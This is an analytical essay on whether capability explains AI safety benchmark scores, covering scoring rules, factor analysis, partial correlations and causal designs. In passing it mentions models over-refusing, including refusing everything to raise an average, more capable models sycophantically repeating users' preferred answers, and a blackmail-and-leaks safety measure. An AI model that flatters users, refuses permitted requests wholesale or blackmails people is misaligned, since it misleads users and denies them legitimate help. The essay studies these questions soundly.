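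The Brier score, which researchers often use to measure calibration, is the sum of a calibration term and an accuracy term, and lower is better. A weak model that answers half the questions correctly and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its calibration term is 0 and its accuracy term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.25. A strong model that answers 90% correctly but always claims to be certain has a calibration term of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and an accuracy term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The strong model scores much better despite being overconfident, because it is more accurate.

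Safetywashing tests this account further in its appendix, using temperature tuning, which removes some calibration error by rescaling a model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely. If the accuracy term drives the Brier score, the score should follow accuracy even more closely after tuning. On MMLU, the Brier score's correlation with chat models' accuracy did rise, from 95.5% to 99.9%, while the correlation for calibration error fell from 20.1% to −8.2%.

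The low figure for calibration error is less reliable than the high one for the Brier score. Ren and colleagues write that their results did not change significantly by dataset, but for chat models the correlation was 47.9% on PIQA and 38.6% on MedQA before tuning. With so few models, these differences could be due to chance. Still, the PIQA result is above the study's cutoff for a low correlation.

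Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But they recommend calibration error even then, because the Brier score also reflects accuracy and is a noisier measure of calibration.

R-Judge's official score has a different weakness. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the test, π. Its score is therefore

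F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

R-Judge has 301 unsafe records out of 571, so the unsafe share π is 0.527, and a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

In the audit's table of scores, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passes 97% of harmless records, while Llama-3.1-8B passes 4%. Yet their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.702 for o3-mini and about 0.70 for Llama (calculated from its other published scores).

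F1 correlates with MMLU much more strongly than specificity does (+0.76 against +0.16). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, which F1 includes and specificity ignores. But recall correlates with MMLU at only +0.40, so neither recall nor specificity alone accounts for the +0.76.

The missing factor is probably how readily each model answers "unsafe". A model that does so often will have high recall and low specificity, and the two correlate at about −0.7 across the 18 models in the audit's main comparison. This readiness seems to have little to do with MMLU. Combining the two error rates cancels much of its effect and leaves the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones, which does rise with MMLU. Balanced accuracy, which also combines the two rates, follows MMLU closely too.

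Free-text answers to TruthfulQA show the same pattern. Chat models' capability correlates at 32.8% with how truthful their answers are and at 23.1% with how informative they are, but at 72.9% with the product of the two. A model can be perfectly truthful by declining to comment and perfectly informative while repeating a myth, but doing well on both at once seems to take more capability.

These scoring rules suit different purposes. A company worried about false alarms should look at specificity, while one that needs a competent reviewer of agent records needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates. Whether capability explains R-Judge scores depends on the scoring rule, so anyone claiming that it does has to specify which rule they used.

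### Two names for one ability

A safety benchmark sometimes correlates with capability because it is itself a capability test. For example, researchers have often used GPQA and QuALITY to study scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. But scores on both benchmarks follow capability about as closely as scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reading.

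Ren and colleagues call this a jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. They add that methods developed on such datasets tend to be relabeled general capability improvements. The warning is fair when accuracy on GPQA is used as a safety score. It applies much less to oversight experiments, which test whether a non-expert can get the right answer out of an expert model that may be misleading them. The results of these experiments depend on the procedure for questioning the model, and no correlation across models' GPQA scores can show whether a procedure works.

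Comparing a safety test with its ordinary counterpart is more informative than looking at the safety test's correlation alone. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and adds typos, misleading rewordings and other disturbances. Its capability correlation for chat models is 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the original GLUE tasks, so the disturbances hardly changed how the score relates to capability. The 65.5% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that robustness to such attacks comes with capability. AdvGLUE++, which has stronger attacks, has a correlation of 45.8%.

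This check also needs some caution, because an average over tasks can hide changes in both directions. On one GLUE task, which involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation rises from 47.3% on the original to 74.2% on AdvGLUE++, while on most others it falls.

### One safety total, several relations

A developer may combine several benchmarks into one safety score and ask how much of that score capability explains. The answer will be hard to interpret if the benchmarks relate to capability in different ways.

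Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their item response models to eight safety benchmarks separately and then looked for common factors in the results of 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Three explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, all of which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, sits at the opposite end.
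- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a health benchmark. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The statistical criteria disagree about the third factor, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" factors robust. They also warn that the factor names summarise a pattern of correlations and are not validated properties. But even two factors undermine a single total. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so their scores partly cancel out in an average. If the average includes more tests of refusal than of over-refusal, a model can also raise it by refusing everything.

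The study has no capability score, so it can't show how any of the three factors relates to capability. Safetywashing provides some indirect evidence because it included two of the same benchmarks. For chat models, it reported a capability correlation of 81.2% for multiple-choice TruthfulQA and −18.2% for plain HarmBench requests. However, it used older models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored TruthfulQA from free-text answers, for which the link to capability was weaker.

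An average of several tests can hide how each one relates to capability. Suppose truthfulness correlates with capability at +0.6 and refusal at −0.4, and the two are unrelated to each other. The average of one test of each correlates with capability at (0.6 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.14, which looks like near-independence. With three interchangeable refusal tests and one truthfulness test, the correlation is (0.6 − 1.2)/√10 = −0.19. Adding two redundant tests changes the sign, and neither average shows that capability is substantially correlated with both truthfulness and refusal.

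### Adjusting for capability with an imperfect score

Instead of asking how far capability explains a safety score, a researcher can ask what the score predicts beyond capability. The usual tool is the partial correlation, the correlation left between two scores after removing from both whatever a third predicts. If x and y are the two scores and c is the capability score,

partial r = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

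If two safety scores each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Controlling for a perfect measure of capability makes the numerator of their partial correlation 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, which correctly shows that nothing else links them.

Real capability scores are imperfect. If the score has a reliability of 0.7, its correlation with true capability is √0.7 = 0.84, so each safety score correlates with it at only 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.67. The adjustment then removes too little:

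partial r = (0.64 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448) = 0.35

A researcher would report that the two benchmarks share something beyond capability, when they share only the part of capability that the score missed.

| Reliability of the capability score | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |

More models would not help. They would only make the false result more precise, and eventually significant.

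Adjusting for capability works only as well as the capability score captures whatever ability affects both safety benchmarks. In the audit's full panel, MMLU and GPQA scores have a reliability of about 0.97, but that figure reflects only error from the choice of questions. If the ability that affects both benchmarks is skill with tools, and two written exams correlate with it at 0.84, then the adjustment is as poor as with a reliability of 0.7, however precise the exam scores are.

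If capability raises one safety score and lowers the other, adjusting too little for it can also bias their correlation downward, leaving a spurious negative correlation or hiding a real positive one. Wang and colleagues mention only this downward bias, noting that errors in the capability score can weaken partial correlations.

The problem probably has little effect on the paper's largest adjusted correlation, +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety. Jailbreak safety correlates with the capability score at only +0.08 in that panel, so the kind of capability the score measures can't have produced much of the agreement. An ability that the two exams don't measure could still have contributed.

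A researcher who knows the reliability can correct for it by dividing r_xc and r_yc by its square root before using the formula. In the example, this brings the partial correlation back to 0. But if the researcher assumes a reliability of 0.8 when the true value is 0.7, a false correlation of 0.18 remains. Reporting the partial correlation for a range of plausible reliabilities is therefore more honest than picking one.

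### When nothing remains after adjustment

A partial correlation near zero is just as easy to overinterpret. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between safety scores and task success after this adjustment, but the intervals were wide for R-Judge specificity (estimate −0.09, interval −0.62 to +0.41) and InjecAgent (estimate +0.16, interval −0.28 to +0.62), as well as for AgentHarm. These results are consistent with anything from safety meaningfully reducing task success to meaningfully increasing it.

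The correlations again depend on how R-Judge is scored. With its official F1 in place of specificity, the adjusted correlation with task success is +0.32, which is still not significant. The adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks changes sign on the same 18 models, from +0.41 with specificity to −0.46 with recall.

Adjusting for capability also changes what the correlation measures. A developer who wants a model that is both safe and useful cares about the unadjusted correlation, because capability is part of what they will deploy. The adjusted correlation is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a safety benchmark adds information beyond a capability score.

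### Describing the models that exist

"Capability explains the score" has at least three meanings, and researchers often start with the weakest and end up with the strongest. The weakest is a description of the models in the panel, among which the more capable ones tend to score higher. Supporting it requires a panel that matches the stated population, reasonably reliable scores and an interval that reflects the uncertainty, but no theory of why the scores agree.

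A correlation can be useful even if it doesn't explain the cause. If capability predicts most of the ranking on a safety benchmark, the benchmark adds little information for someone who already has the capability scores, and a developer might save the cost of running it. This is true even if the agreement comes entirely from developers' habits, but only as long as those habits continue. Even then, a benchmark that usually agrees with capability can identify the one model that is capable but unsafe.

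### Predicting the next model

The second meaning is that a new model's capability score will predict its safety score. The direct test is to fit the relation between the two scores on older models, use it to predict the safety scores of newer ones, and compare the errors with those of a simple guess, such as the older models' average safety score.

A high correlation between predicted and actual scores for new models does not show that the predictions are accurate. Suppose the models used to fit a line average 65 on a safety benchmark, and the line predicts 75, 78 and 81 for three stronger models that actually score 60, 63 and 66. The correlation is 1, but each prediction is 15 points too high. Guessing the old average of 65 for all three would have been wrong by at most 5 points.

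Kearns uses prediction to test whether a capability measure is good. One method in the comparison comes from Ruan and colleagues (2024), who reduced benchmark results to a few principal components and used them to predict performance on new tasks. Kearns argues that such components are not well suited to this because each one accounts for as much of the variation in the observed scores as possible, including variation due to quirks of the benchmarks in the data.

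Kearns left out tasks, which tests whether a capability measure carries over to a new benchmark. Testing whether it carries over to a new generation of models requires leaving out models instead. Choosing those models at random makes the test too easy, because a left-out model will often have closely related models in the panel. Leaving out the newest releases, or all of one developer's models, is a more realistic test.

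When Wang and colleagues enlarged their panel, they predicted a range for the correlation between capability and misalignment safety. They also wrote down a result that would count as failure, a correlation of −0.35 or lower with a p-value below 0.05. Their notes have no independent timestamp, and they predicted a correlation instead of individual models' scores. Even so, few studies of this kind specify such a result in advance.

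### Raising capability with the recipe held fixed

The strongest sense of "explains" is causal, meaning that if a developer made a model more capable and changed nothing else, its safety score would rise by a certain amount. A correlation across released models can't establish this, partly because the way a developer trains a model can affect both its capability and safety scores. Establishing it requires training experiments in which the researcher sets capability and safety training independently.

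A simple version trains a small and a large model, each with and without the same safety training. These are invented safety scores:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 30 | 20 |
| With safety training | 60 | 80 |

Without safety training, the larger size lowers the score by 10 points, perhaps because the model gives more competent help with harmful requests. With safety training, the larger size raises the score by 20 points, perhaps because the model learns better from the training. So capability has no single effect on the score. If the released models were small ones without safety training and large ones with it, an observer would see a difference of 50 points, which matches neither effect.

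The researcher would have to repeat each training run several times, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. The researcher would also have to define "holding the recipe fixed". A larger model could get the same number of safety examples as the small one, or a number that grows with its size, and the two choices may well give different results.

"Raising capability" is ambiguous too. A developer can use more parameters, better data or longer reasoning before each answer, and a safety score may not respond to all of them in the same way. For a causal question, one advantage of model size over a capability score is that a developer can set it directly.

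Simpler designs answer part of the question. Merrill and colleagues compare four Llama models; comparing models of different sizes from one release keeps the training recipe roughly constant. Applying a new safety technique to one model and changing nothing else shows the effect of the technique, but not of capability.

### The case for a screen

Ren and colleagues want the correlation mainly as a quick check on whether a benchmark could reward developers for capability alone. Their main argument is that relying on verbal arguments instead is worse. For most of the research areas they cover, they give plausible arguments on both sides. For adversarial robustness, one argument is that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks, so scaling will solve the problem. The counterargument is that people still fall for optical illusions, and that attackers get smarter too. Such arguments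 did not predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, whereas a correlation is easy to compute once the scores exist.

Ren and colleagues argue that researchers have tended to gradually stop following rules for using benchmarks, such as comparing safety techniques only on the same model. For example, early work on image classifiers that cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general performance, but later work moved to measures that did not. They would therefore rather have benchmarks that control for capability by design, as calibration error does and the Brier score doesn't.

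The screen is also meant to help divide scarce effort. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argues that safety researchers may have only a small computing budget while AI systems automate AI research, and should not use it on goals that amount to making models smarter. On this view, a high correlation can also be a success, because the ideal training technique would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that later models became safer as they improved.

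### Objections to it

A commenter in the forum discussion objected that the correlation measures how AI has progressed so far, not a property of the benchmark. More capable models came out later, when developers had more safety techniques to apply, and this alone could produce a correlation. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could turn from negative to positive with no change in the test. The commenter added that a benchmark's designers could lower its correlation by including more models with extra safety training in the panel.

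A co-author accepted most of this, replying that correlations don't establish an intrinsic or causal connection, that they depend on the capability tests and the models, and that the team doesn't claim they will persist in more capable models. The co-author defended them as "a practical starting point" for asking which safety problems will remain. The co-author also thinks the method makes most sense among models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasized this idea more.

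The reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper makes. Ren and colleagues write that TruthfulQA performance is "highly determined by general upstream capabilities", which is a causal statement, and their main results pool models from eight developers with different training recipes. Restricting the analysis to one model family would also leave at most eight chat models, too few for a useful confidence interval.

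Researchers may draw either of two incompatible conclusions from a high correlation between capability and scores on a safety benchmark. They may dismiss the benchmark as only measuring capability, or leave the safety problem alone because they expect capability to solve it. The second conclusion requires that the benchmark captures the safety property, which the first denies. Ren and colleagues state this condition when they advise researchers to move on from such problems, but the correlation can't show whether a benchmark meets it.

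Whether truthfulness appears to improve with capability depends on the test. Among chat models, TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but the more capable models in the same panel were also more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer. Ren and colleagues take results like this as a sign that tests of common misconceptions miss dishonesty that depends on the situation. Researchers who dropped truthfulness because the TruthfulQA correlation suggested it was improving would have abandoned a problem that was worse in the more capable models on the other test.
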